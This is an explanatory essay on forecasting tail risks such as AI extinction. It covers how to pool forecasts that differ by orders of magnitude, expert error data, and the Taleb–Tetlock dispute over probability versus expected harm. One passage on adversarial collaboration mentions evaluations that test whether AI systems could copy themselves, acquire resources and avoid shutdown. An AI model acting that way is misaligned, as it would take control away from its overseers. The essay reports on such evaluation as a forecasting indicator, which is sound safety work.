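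Adding up separate answers can have the opposite effect. People sometimes give a war within the next three years a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give to it starting in each of those years. An organiser who asks about every route separately and adds the answers may therefore get a much higher figure than one who shows forecasters the same list and asks for a single total. Karger and colleagues recommend checking for such inconsistencies, especially where forecasts can't be checked against outcomes. An inconsistency means that at least one answer is wrong, although consistent answers can be wrong too.

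### Conditional trees and near-term indicators

A conditional tree connects a distant outcome to earlier events that forecasters can observe. At each branch, the forecaster states how likely the earlier event is and how likely the distant outcome would be with and without it.

Suppose someone puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5%. She gives a 20% chance that a certain warning sign will appear by 2030, and says her estimate would then rise to 15%. If it doesn't appear, her estimate has to fall to 2.5%, because

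0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%.

If she had said her estimate would stay at 5% without the sign, her answers would contradict each other. These numbers also imply that the sign has a 60% chance of appearing if extinction is coming and an 18% chance if it isn't. The ratio, about 3.4, measures how strong the sign is as evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute built trees of this kind from interviews with AI specialists. In results published in 2024, it compared the tree questions that would resolve by 2030 with popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Eight superforecasters' conditional forecasts implied that the average tree question was nine times as informative as the popular ones about whether AI will cause human extinction. This figure measures how much the superforecasters expected to learn, and they could be wrong about what predicts extinction.

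Near-term indicators work best in a group. Karger and colleagues look for indicators that are each strongly related to the long-run outcome but weakly related to each other.

In the tournament, the experts expected developers to spend about $65 million on the largest AI training run by the end of 2024, and the superforecasters expected $35 million. But the experts' forecasts of training costs had little connection to their beliefs about extinction. The groups disagreed more about economic growth. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Growth looks like a better indicator because it reflects AI's effects on the world and not just its abilities, though the evidence may come too late to act on.

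### The dispute between 20% and 0.12%

In 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree look together for evidence that would change their minds. Its 22 participants included AI specialists worried about extinction or a similar catastrophe, and sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the 20% doesn't represent AI experts in general.

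Neither group moved far towards the other. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would narrow the gap. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants' answers implied that learning the result would narrow the gap by about 1 percentage point out of 20.

Bayes' rule helps to explain why the expected change was so small. A warning sign with an evidence ratio of 3.4 would raise an estimate from 20% to 46%, but from 0.12% to only 0.4%. Raising a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If both sides agree on the ratio, their odds differ by the same factor after the sign as before it, so a question can bring their odds closer only if they disagree about how strong the evidence from its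 answer would be.

The groups were much closer when asked about a longer period and a broader range of outcomes. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their dispute may therefore be about when the harm would come and what form it would take.

### Market prices and bets

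Prediction markets pay people to correct mistaken probabilities, but the reward can be too low when the probability is small and the event is years away. Consider a contract that pays $1 if an impossible event happens within five years. If its price is 18 cents, a trader can bet against the event for 82 cents and collect $1 after five years. But 82 cents invested at 4% interest also grows to about $1 in that time. If the exchange pays no interest on stakes, the trader gains almost nothing by correcting the price.

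In general, with an interest rate r and a wait of T years, betting against an impossible event is profitable only if the price is above

1 − 1/(1 + r)^T.

At 4%, this limit is 3.8% for one year, 17.8% for five years and 62% for 25 years. Suppose every trader thinks an event has a 1% chance of happening within five years. None would pay more than 0.8 cents to bet on it, and none would bet against it unless the price were above 18.6 cents. Any price in between could persist, and trading fees widen the range. An exchange could remove most of this problem by paying interest on stakes.

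Paying interest doesn't make a bet on extinction worthwhile, because nobody would be left to collect. A contract that pays out only if everyone dies is therefore worth nothing to its buyer, whatever the true probability of extinction.

In a prepaid bet, the sceptic pays the worried person now, and the worried person repays a larger sum later if humanity survives. Suppose the sceptic pays $1,000, repayment is due in ten years, and both could otherwise earn 4% a year. A sceptic who puts the risk of extinction over that period at 0.12% would want at least $1,482 back. A worried person who puts it at 20% would be willing to repay up to $1,850. They can agree on any amount in between.

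The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed at 2% above inflation, the bet made financial sense for him only if he thought the chance of the world ending was above about 35%. If his borrowing rate had been 5.5% above inflation, the bet would have been acceptable even if he saw no risk.

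Prepaid bets are therefore too crude for small probabilities. In the ten-year example, someone who puts the risk at 1% would agree to repay up to $1,495, and someone who puts it at 0.1% would agree to repay up to $1,482. The $13 difference is small compared with the sceptic's risk that the other person can't or won't repay.

In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish suggested looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to be dead, have less reason to save, so lenders should demand a higher rate. In a standard model,

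real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth in consumption,

where θ measures how much less people value extra money as they get richer. They argued that the low long-term rates of the time meant that markets didn't expect AI to transform the economy or destroy humanity soon.

This method is much better at detecting expected growth than a small risk of extinction. If θ is 1, expecting consumption to grow by 10% a year instead of 2% raises the rate by 8 percentage points. A 20% risk of extinction spread evenly over the years to 2100 raises it by only 0.3 points, a 3% risk by 0.04 and a 0.38% risk by 0.005. Changes in government borrowing or central-bank policy would easily hide the last two increases. Low rates could also mean that investors haven't thought about AI extinction, or that they are saving more because they fear losing their jobs to AI.

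### Whether such estimates should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways to make such an estimate. The first is to use the frequency of similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but AI extinction has no such precedents. The second is to calculate the risk from theory, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts, but nobhas a comparable theory of advanced AI. The third is personal judgement, but forecasters' track records don't cover events this rare. They concluded that governments shouldn't impose burdensome restrictions based on these estimates, and should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

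The usual reply is that any policy implies some probability, even if nobody states it. Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, made this point to Taleb, who would rather strengthen institutions against extreme events than estimate their probability. Karger and colleagues argue that such protection is very expensive, so governments must set priorities, which requires probabilities.

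A break-even calculation makes the implied probability explicit. If a policy costs C and removes a fraction f of a risk whose loss is L, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when

p > C / (f × L).

Suppose a policy costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of human extinction from AI, and that a government values the loss at $8,000 trillion, or $1 million for each of 8 billion people. The policy is then worthwhile if the risk is above 1 in 80,000. A government that rejects it must think the risk is lower, doubt that the policy would work, or value the loss differently.

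This calculation only needs an estimate on the correct side of the threshold. The $10 billion policy is worthwhile at both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. If the policy cost $10 trillion, the threshold would be 1.25%, and the two groups' estimates would lead to opposite decisions. Karger recommends that anyone using the tournament's results check whether their conclusion is the same at 0.3% and 3%. If it is, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. If it changes, they should be much less confident in it.

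The reply is convincing up to a point, because doing nothing is also a policy. But it doesn't make the estimates any more reliable, and the public's answers are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them. The $10 billion policy looks worthwhile at the public's estimate of 2% but not at 1 in 30 million, and the institute had changed only the way it asked. Until someone runs the same test on experts and superforecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection remains strong even for policies with a very low threshold.

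## Combining forecasts that differ by orders of magnitude

Suppose five people put the chance of an AI disaster at 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. Their mean is 2.2%, while their median and the geometric mean of their odds are both about 0.1%. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $22 million using the mean and about $1 million using either of the other two methods. The extinction estimates described earlier differ even more than these.

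The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

This amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. For the five forecasts, the pooled odds are 0.00102, or a probability of 0.102%.

### What each average assumes

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the forecasters is right and each is equally likely to be right. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether an emergency shutdown is connected. One thinks it is and puts the chance of an accident at 1 in a million, while the other thinks it isn't and says 20%. If each is equally likely to be right about the shutdown, the chance of an accident is 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.05%, which is far too low to use in deciding whether to switch the machine on. *Average probabilities,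 not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean in a similar case, where someone hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know whom to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%.

The mean depends heavily on the highest answer. In the panel of five, one person's answer accounts for 90% of the mean. If that person said 10% only because it sounded like a small number, the mean is badly wrong.

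The geometric mean of odds suits a panel whose members are all estimating the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also responds consistently to new evidence, since the pooled odds rise tenfold if everyone multiplies their odds by ten. But it is very sensitive to answers near zero. If the lowest forecaster said one in a billion instead of one in 100,000, the pooled probability would fall from 0.1% to 0.016%, and a single answer of 0 would make it 0.

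The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are, so it works if most of the panel is roughly right and a minority may be wildly wrong. It is hard to manipulate, and it improved accuracy substantially in the 2022 tournament. However, it also isn't affected by how worried a minority is, even when they have good reason. If the two highest forecasters both moved to 50%, the median would still be 0.1%.

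Medians may also fail to sum to 100%. Suppose three people each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the others. The median for every scenario is 10%, so the medians sum to only 30%. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues report averages for LEAP's questions about AI scenarios.

People probably disagree about extinction risk both because they have different models of the world and because they struggle to express tiny probabilities. Even a small chance that the disagreement comes from different models can raise the combined estimate substantially. Someone who gives a 10% chance that one of the five estimates is right, and a 90% chance that all five are noisy estimates of their geometric mean, 0.1%, ends up at 0.3%.

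### Extremising

Extremising means moving an average away from 50%. It makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each sees independent evidence that triples the odds. Each says 75%, and so does any average of the two. But someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by nine and say 90%. The usual correction raises the pooled odds to a power a:

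extremised odds = (pooled odds)^a, with a above 1.

Here the right value of a is 2. If both people had seen the same evidence, it would be 1, and no correction would be needed.

An organiser can estimate *a* from resolved questions, but the same value changes forecasts near zero by a much larger factor. With *a* = 1.5, a forecast of 30% falls to 22%, while one of 0.1% falls to 0.003%, a factor of 32. Tournament questions mostly have probabilities between 10% and 90%, so they provide almost no evidence that the larger correction is right.

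Extremising can even move the average in the wrong direction, because it pushes away from 50%, which is a poor starting point for a rare event. Suppose two forecasters both know that a type of accident has a base rate of 0.1%, and each finds independent evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. Each forecasts about 1%. Their combined evidence implies 9%, but extremising their average with a = 2 gives 0.01%, about 900 times too low. Moving the average away from the base rate instead of from 50% fixes this, but AI extinction has no agreed base rate, so leaving the average alone seems safer.

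### Why averages of point forecasts can fail

A point forecast is a single number for a quantity. Roger Cooke's *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026) compares expert forecasts from several fields, collected over decades, with the true values. The errors of the point forecasts vary widely and appear to be very heavy-tailed. Adding experts or choosing a more diverse panel made the average of point forecasts worse. When experts gave probability distributions, larger or more diverse panels had better statistical accuracy (a measure of calibration), which was associated with smaller errors. Cooke concludes that analysts shouldn't combine point forecasts at all.

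Cooke's earlier conference paper *Wisdom or Madness* (2025) reports data of this kind from 40 panels, each with at least ten experts. The 698 experts made 10,189 forecasts of 586 quantities with known true values. They gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and Cooke treats the 50% quantile as the point forecast. He divides each error by the true value, so an error of 2 means the forecast missed by twice the true value.

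A simulation in the conference paper shows why such errors are hard to average. Cooke drew 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 and plotted the average of the first two, the first three and so on. The average soon settled. He then inverted the same numbers, so that 0.1 became 10 and 0.001 became 1,000. Now the average kept jumping as very large values appeared, and repeating the simulation gave a different path each time.

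If u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then 1/u is above x exactly when u is below 1/x, which has probability 1/x for any x above 1. The values of 1/u therefore follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, which has an infinite mean. Taking ten times as many draws typically raises their average by about 2.3, however many there were before.

Averages settle for any distribution with a finite mean, so Cooke's claim that they settle only for thin-tailed quantities is too strong. But they can settle extremely slowly. At a tail index of 1.1, halving the typical error of an average takes about 2,000 times as many draws, compared with four times for a bell curve.

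The experts' errors behaved like the inverted numbers. Cooke also averaged the experts' medians for each quantity and measured the error of that average. For one quantity with a very small true value, the average was wrong by about eight orders of magnitude. Even after he removed all quantities with true values below 0.1, the average error kept growing as he added more of the remaining 535.

His error measure contributes to this. A forecast of 100 for a true value of 1 has an error of 99, while a forecast of 1 for a true value of 100 has an error of only 0.99. But the pattern also appears in other data. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examines over 169,000 estimates and forecasts in 73 data sets and finds more extreme errors than a bell curve would produce. This doesn't establish an infinite mean, which would require a much heavier tail.

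### Why a larger panel can do worse

Suppose each expert has a 98% chance of giving the right answer and a 2% chance of giving an answer 1,000 times too high. A panel of five has a 10% chance of including at least one such answer, and a panel of 50 has a 64% chance. One bad answer makes the average about 200 times too high in the small panel and 21 times too high in the large one. The larger panel's average is therefore wrong much more often, but usually by less, and the expected error is the same for both.

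Adding experts chosen at random from the same pool can't increase the expected absolute error of the average forecast, provided that this error is finite. If the distribution of forecasts has an infinite mean, there is no such guarantee. With a tail index of 0.8, for example, making the panel ten times as large raises its typical average by a factor of about 1.8.

The evidence that this happens in practice is limited. In Cooke's conference data, the correlation between panel size and error is only weakly positive. The 40 panels also answered different questions, so the larger panels may have had harder ones.

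Averaging the experts' medians was barely better than picking an expert at random. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, explains that averaging helps only if some forecasts are too low and others too high. If the true value is 200 and two experts say 150 and 300, their errors average 75, but their mean of 225 is off by only 25. If they say 300 and 500, their errors average 200, and their mean of 400 is also off by 200.

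Heavy-tailed errors also change how to interpret a disagreement between forecasters. Suppose two forecasters answer 0 and 10, with typical errors of about 1. If their errors follow a normal distribution, the most likely value is 5. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has a tail index of 1, values near 0 or near 10 are each about seven times as likely as 5, because one forecaster has probably made a large mistake. Bordley shows that combining several Cauchy forecasts can produce a curve with one peak, several peaks or a flat top.

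Averages work well for some quantities. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) analyses more than 10,000 contests among professional forecasters of the US economy. Two methods of combining their forecasts each had a mean error of around 20%, compared with 15% for the winner of each contest and 31% for a standard statistical model. These forecasters predict familiar quantities with long records, whereas forecasts of damage from a new type of AI accident seem more likely to resemble Cooke's data.

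### Combining distributions first

If experts give distributions, an analyst can average their probabilities for each range of values and take the median of the result. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) used 49 studies to compare this method with averaging the experts' medians. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground-beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

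The table gives the average errors Cooke reported in 2025, as multiples of the true value. Performance weighting gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions.

| Method | Panels | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of experts' medians | 49 | 1,472 |
| Median of combined distribution, equal weights | 49 | 3.8 |
| Median of combined distribution, performance weights | 49 | 2.2 |
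| Average of experts' medians | 40 with at least ten experts | 23,221 |
| Median of the expert with the best statistical accuracy | 40 with at least ten experts | 6.3 |

A few enormous misses probably account for most of the figures of 1,472 and 23,221. On a typical question, the advantage is much smaller. Cooke and his co-authors used a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme cases. By that measure, the errors from averaging medians were 1.46 times as large as those from the equally weighted combination and 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted one. Cooke and his co-authors describe these differences as error reductions of 46% and 65%, but the ratios correspond to reductions of 32% and 39%.

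Some of the gain may come from taking a median at the end rather than from using distributions. If every expert were certain of a single number, the median of the combined distribution would be the median of those numbers, which also resists outliers. The 2020 comparison includes averages of the experts' medians but not the median of those medians, so it can't separate the two effects. Cooke's advice against combining point forecasts by any method therefore seems too broad, and the median is still a reasonable choice when a panel has given only single numbers.

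### Weighting experts by their performance

Performance weighting starts with calibration questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn. An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If the observed shares for N questions are s₁ to s₄ and the expected shares are p₁ to p₄, the mismatch is

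2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least as large as the one observed by chance. Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. For the first, 2, 8, 9 and 1 of the true values fall in the four intervals, and for the second, 3, 6, 5 and 6 do. Their scores are about 0.83 and 0.0006. The analyst multiplies each score by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower distributions, and uses the product to set the weights. The second expert would need to be about 1,400 times as informative as the first to get the same weight, so overconfident experts have almost no influence.

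Experts differ in statistical accuracy. About three quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies scored below 5%. To check whether these differences were luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly exchanged answers between members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were only noise, the original panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of the scrambled versions in about 2.5 of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

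The weights were also set using 80% of the calibration questions and tested on the rest. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower distributions, since average statistical accuracy was slightly worse with performance weights (0.43 against 0.54). The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 16 calibration questions, eight experts received weight in at least one of the 560 possible splits of the questions. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the split.

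These panels have about 14 calibration questions on average, which is a more serious limit for extreme outcomes. With so few questions, a calibrated expert would expect fewer than one true value to fall above their 95% quantile. The method can identify experts whose ranges are much too narrow, but it can't show which expert is right about a 1 in 1,000 case.

### What happens to the tail

Analysts commonly combine distributions by averaging either the probabilities that forecasters give to each range of values or the values they give for each quantile. Suppose one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging quantiles gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely, while averaging probabilities leaves most of the probability in the experts' original intervals.

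Cooke and colleagues call averaging quantiles a "rather severe mistake" because it produces overconfident results. The review *Forecasting* notes that averaging quantiles can be sharper and better calibrated than averaging probabilities. Both can be true, for different panels. Averaging quantiles removes random error in where experts centre their distributions, which helps if those distributions are suitably wide. However, it also removes real uncertainty when experts disagree because they believe different things about the world.

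Now suppose one of n forecasters has a Pareto tail with index α, and everyone else has a thinner tail. Far enough out, the others contribute almost nothing. Averaging probabilities therefore leaves 1/n of the heaviest forecaster's exceedance probability:

P(X > x) ≈ (1/n) × (m/x)^α

Averaging quantiles divides that forecaster's extreme values by n instead, which gives

P(X > x) ≈ (m/(x/(1/n)))^α = n^(−α) × (m/x)^α.

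The tail index is the same in both cases. Averaging quantiles shrinks the tail only by a constant factor, as the table shows for an illustrative panel of five.

| Heaviest tail index in the panel | Share of that forecaster's exceedance probability left after averaging probabilities | Share left after averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 1.1 | 20% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 28% |

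Averaging quantiles instead of probabilities makes a large difference when tails are moderately heavy but hardly any at a tail index of 1.1. Below 1, it makes extreme outcomes more likely. Both methods give the same mean, because the mean of a distribution is the average of all its quantiles. An insurer who needs only the expected loss would therefore get the same answer from either, and that answer would be infinite if even one forecaster's distribution had an index of 1 or below.

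Averaging the logarithms of the quantiles does change the tail index. If one forecaster has an index of 1.1 and the other four have an index of 3, the combined forecast has an index of about 2.2. As with the geometric mean of odds, this is sensible if the heaviest tail is probably a mistake but dangerous otherwise.

LEAP's headline figures are medians across experts for each quantile, so they hardly reflect a heavy tail that only a minority expects. Its pooled distributions keep such a tail because the institute averages the experts' probabilities rather than their quantiles. They also preserve disagreement among the experts, which averaging quantiles would remove entirely if all their distributions had the same shape and width. The pooled distribution is therefore the better starting point for estimating an expected loss, although its tail still depends on the institute's choice of curve.

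## Why a good probability can give a bad estimate of harm

A forecaster can be right about how likely a disaster is and still badly misjudge the expected loss, because the probability doesn't determine how large the disaster will be. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who studies extreme risk, and Philip Tetlock wrote a paper on this in 2013, but they have since disagreed about what follows from it. Taleb and his co-authors think skill at yes-or-no questions is useless for managing extreme risks, while Tetlock and his co-authors think it helps with part of that task.

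### Bets and exposures

Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish "binaries", which pay a fixed amount if an event happens, from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoff varies with the size of the event. A bet on an election is a binary, while a company's profit is a vanilla exposure because a "profitable" company could make $1 or $10 billion. They argue that most real exposures are vanilla, and that people often answer the easier yes-or-no question instead of estimating the payoff.

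They use the First World War as an example in an extract reprinted by the investment site Hedge Fund Alpha. A few observers foresaw a war between Europe's great powers, but almost nobody foresaw that it would kill 20 million people. Those observers would have earned an excellent score on a tournament question about whether war would break out.

In his later paper on binary forecasts and real payoffs, Taleb describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. Suppose, for illustration, that the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. The bet loses money 70% of the time but gains 2.3% on average.

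In another of his examples, a fund earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's price move, and forecasts that the average move over seven days will be below 1. If the price moves by 1 on five days and 0 on two, the average is 0.71, so the forecast is correct and the fund gains 2. If the price doesn't move for six days and then moves by 5, the average is again 0.71 and the forecast is still correct, but the fund loses 18.

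Taleb says something similar happened to Morgan Stanley in 2007. It expected property prices to fall and took a position that would gain from a mild fall but lose heavily from a severe one. The bank was right that prices would fall, but it lost $10 billion because the fall was severe.

### Expected harm above a threshold

Taleb's mathematical argument is about the common shortcut of multiplying a threshold by the probability of exceeding it. A 1% chance of more than 1,000 deaths then becomes 10 expected deaths. This is right only if every disaster above the threshold kills exactly 1,000 people.

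Let X be the size of the harm, f its probability density and K the threshold. The expected harm from cases above K is

H(K) = ∫ x f(x) dx, from x = K to infinity.

Each x in this range consists of K plus an excess, x − K. The excess is made up of small steps du between K and x, and a step at level u counts only if X exceeds u, which has probability P(X > u). Adding up the steps gives

H(K) = K · P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > u) du, from u = K to infinity.

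This is the central identity in *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023), the latest paper in the dispute. The first term is the shortcut, and the second is the part the shortcut leaves out, which depends on the probability of exceeding each higher threshold.

If the tail beyond K is Pareto with index α, then P(X > u) = P(X > K) · (K/u)^α. For α above 1, the second term equals K · P(X > K)/(α − 1), so

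H(K) = α/(α − 1) · K · P(X > K).

The expected harm is therefore 1.5 times the shortcut at a tail index of 3, 3 times at 1.5 and 11 times at 1.1, and it is infinite at 1 or below.

Raising the threshold makes the shortcut more accurate with a bell curve, but not with a Pareto tail. Taleb calculates that, for a bell curve, the full figure is 1.36 times the shortcut when the threshold has a 10% chance of being exceeded, but only 1.06 times when the chance is 1 in 10,000. Someone used to thin-tailed quantities could reasonably conclude that the shortcut works best for the rarest cases.

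Taleb also calculates what false probability would make the shortcut give the right expected harm. At an index of 1.16, it is about seven times the true probability, so someone who gives 7% to a 1% risk would get roughly the right answer. He uses this to challenge psychologists who say people overestimate small risks, since people asked about floods or botulism may be including severity in their answers. The calculation doesn't show that people think this way, though they may. Inflating probabilities is also a poor remedy, because at an index of 1.1, a 10% risk would need a stated probability of 110%.

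Probability and expected harm can even move in opposite directions. Suppose harm follows a lognormal distribution whose mean stays fixed while σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, increases. When σ is 1, the chance of exceeding the mean is 31%, and those cases contribute 69% of the mean. When σ is 4, the chance is 2.3%, but those cases contribute 98%. A forecaster could therefore be correct to lower the probability from 31% to 2.3% even though the expected harm from such cases had risen.

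### The 2022 exchange

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo began the open dispute in 2020 with *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, which the *International Journal of Forecasting* published in 2022. They were mainly replying to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had complained early in the COVID-19 pandemic that governments were acting without reliable data. They argued that pandemic deaths have a tail index below 1, so the average of past pandemics is no guide to the next. In practice, they would treat any quantity with an index of 2.5 or below as impossible to forecast. The review *Forecasting* repeats this rule, but Cirillo wrote that part, so it isn't independent support.

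The rule is about forecasting the mean. Taleb and his co-authors accept that the chance of exceeding a threshold can be forecast even when the mean can't, because each outcome counts only as 0 or 1. In 1,000 fair bets, for example, the chance of winning 750 or more is below 1 in a billion billion. By contrast, one extreme loss can outweigh everything else in a heavy-tailed record. They think forecasters choose yes-or-no questions because these are easier to work with, although risk managers need to know how large the outcomes are.

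A footnote in the same paper caused most of the controversy. It described using superforecasting tournaments instead of extreme value theory to assess tails as a "masquerade". Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values of a quantity.

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that the tournaments never had that aim. US intelligence agencies sponsored them to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers deliberately left out very unlikely events. On more than 400 questions over four years, the winning programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market whose traders had access to classified information.

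This answers the accusation of pretence well, but superforecasters' estimates of extreme risks still have no track record to support them.

Their second reply is that better probabilities reduce false alarms. By their approximate curves, a decision-maker relying on ordinary forecasters would have to act on 31% of the harmless threats to catch half of the real ones. With superforecasters, this falls to 16%. If 10 of 1,000 possible threats are real, catching five of them would mean about 307 false alarms with ordinary forecasters and 158 with superforecasters.

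Avoiding about 150 needless responses could save a lot of money. But catching five of the ten threats doesn't necessarily prevent half of the harm. If the harm per threat is heavy-tailed, one of the five missed threats could do more damage than the other nine combined.

Later results on nuclear weapons are better than these curves. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, analysed expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire them. Acting whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the cases, with a false-positive rate of 4%. But 3 of the 23 countries in their 25-year comparison acquired the weapons, so these events were too common to test skill in the tail. The questions also didn't cover how much damage the weapons might do.

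Tetlock's third reply is that precaution itself requires judgements of probability. Taleb and colleagues admit that some claims about risk are frivolous, and they limit their strictest precautions to systemic risks that can multiply, as an epidemic does when each patient infects others. Tetlock and colleagues answer that someone still has to decide which claims are frivolous. Otherwise, they say, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a technology such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

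Taleb's criterion excludes some risks without using probabilities. Car accidents, for instance, are excluded because they aren't contagious. But every new respiratory virus meets the criterion, so a government still has to decide which viruses to prioritize.

Tetlock and his co-authors concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. Nobody has tested whether teams selected and trained in this way can handle tail risks, and neither side knows how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears. Tetlock and his co-authors also accept that estimating the risk of a war with millions of deaths would require full distributions and different scoring rules, such as the log score.

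*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper on AI forecasters, treats improving short-run probabilities and planning for tail risks as separate, complementary tasks. But it argues that current scoring doesn't penalise forecasters enough for ignoring tail risks, and warns that users who see a low forecast may act as though there were no risk.

### How errors carry over from probability to size

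In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues deny that the two approaches are complementary, which Taleb says is why he refused to take part in the intelligence agencies' forecasting exercise. They claim that skill at predicting exceedance probabilities provides "no information" about expected harm, and they add a new result about errors.

For a Pareto tail with minimum m, the exceedance probability is P = (m/K)^α. Solving for the threshold gives

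K = m · P^(−1/α).

Halving the probability therefore multiplies the corresponding threshold by 2^(1/α), which is a factor of four when the tail index α is 0.5. For example, if there is a 1% chance of more than 1 million deaths, there is a 0.5% chance of more than 4 million. The table gives the factor for two sizes of error.

| Tail index | Threshold error if the probability is wrong by a factor of 2 | Threshold error if the probability is wrong by a factor of 10 |
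|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |

The threshold error is larger than the probability error only when the index is below 1. Taleb and his co-authors say that pandemics and wars have an index below 1.

Even modest doubt about the probability can make the mean threshold infinite. A beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b, can represent that doubt. The mean threshold is finite only if the index α is greater than 1/a. For example, a beta distribution with a = 2 and b = 198 has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. If α is 0.5, the mean threshold is infinite, because probabilities close to zero correspond to enormous disasters.

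This is a serious problem for anyone who starts with a probability and needs a size, such as the Dutch engineers whom Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo praise for designing dykes around extreme sea levels. A government that asks for the chance of more than 1 million deaths starts with the size instead. If the forecaster has the right tail index but gives twice the correct probability, the formula for H(K) gives an expected harm that is also only twice the correct value.

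In an example from *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb lowers the tail index α from about 1.23 to 1.01. This doubles the chance of exceeding a threshold from 2% to 4% and makes the expected payoff 37 times as large. The higher probability accounts for a factor of 2, and the heavier tail accounts for a factor of 19, because α/(α − 1) rises from 5.4 to 101. The example therefore shows the importance of the tail index much more than the danger of small errors in a probability. In practice the two can be hard to separate, since a forecaster who learns that large accidents are twice as common as expected should probably reconsider the tail index too.

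Taleb and colleagues also challenge Tetlock to show that refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. That change raises the expected harm by 13% if the severity is unchanged, which would rarely change a decision. Lowering the tail index from 1.5 to 1.1 would multiply the expected harm from events above a given threshold by 3.7, with the probability unchanged. But Tetlock and his co-authors had used the example of a US president who saw early warnings and raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, which makes the expected harm ten times as large. Each side chose an example that suits its argument, and whether a better probability is useful depends on how wrong the old one was.

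### What several thresholds reveal

Probabilities can provide information about harm, as a numerical example shows. Suppose a forecaster gives the following illustrative probabilities for deaths in an AI disaster. When K is 0 in the identity, expected deaths equal the integral of the exceedance probability over all death tolls. That probability is at least 3% between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, for example, so this range adds at least 9,000 × 3% = 270 expected deaths.

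| Threshold | Chance of more deaths | Minimum added to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 3% | 270 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 900 |
| 1 million | 0.3% | 2,700 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 9,000 |
| Total | | 12,970 |

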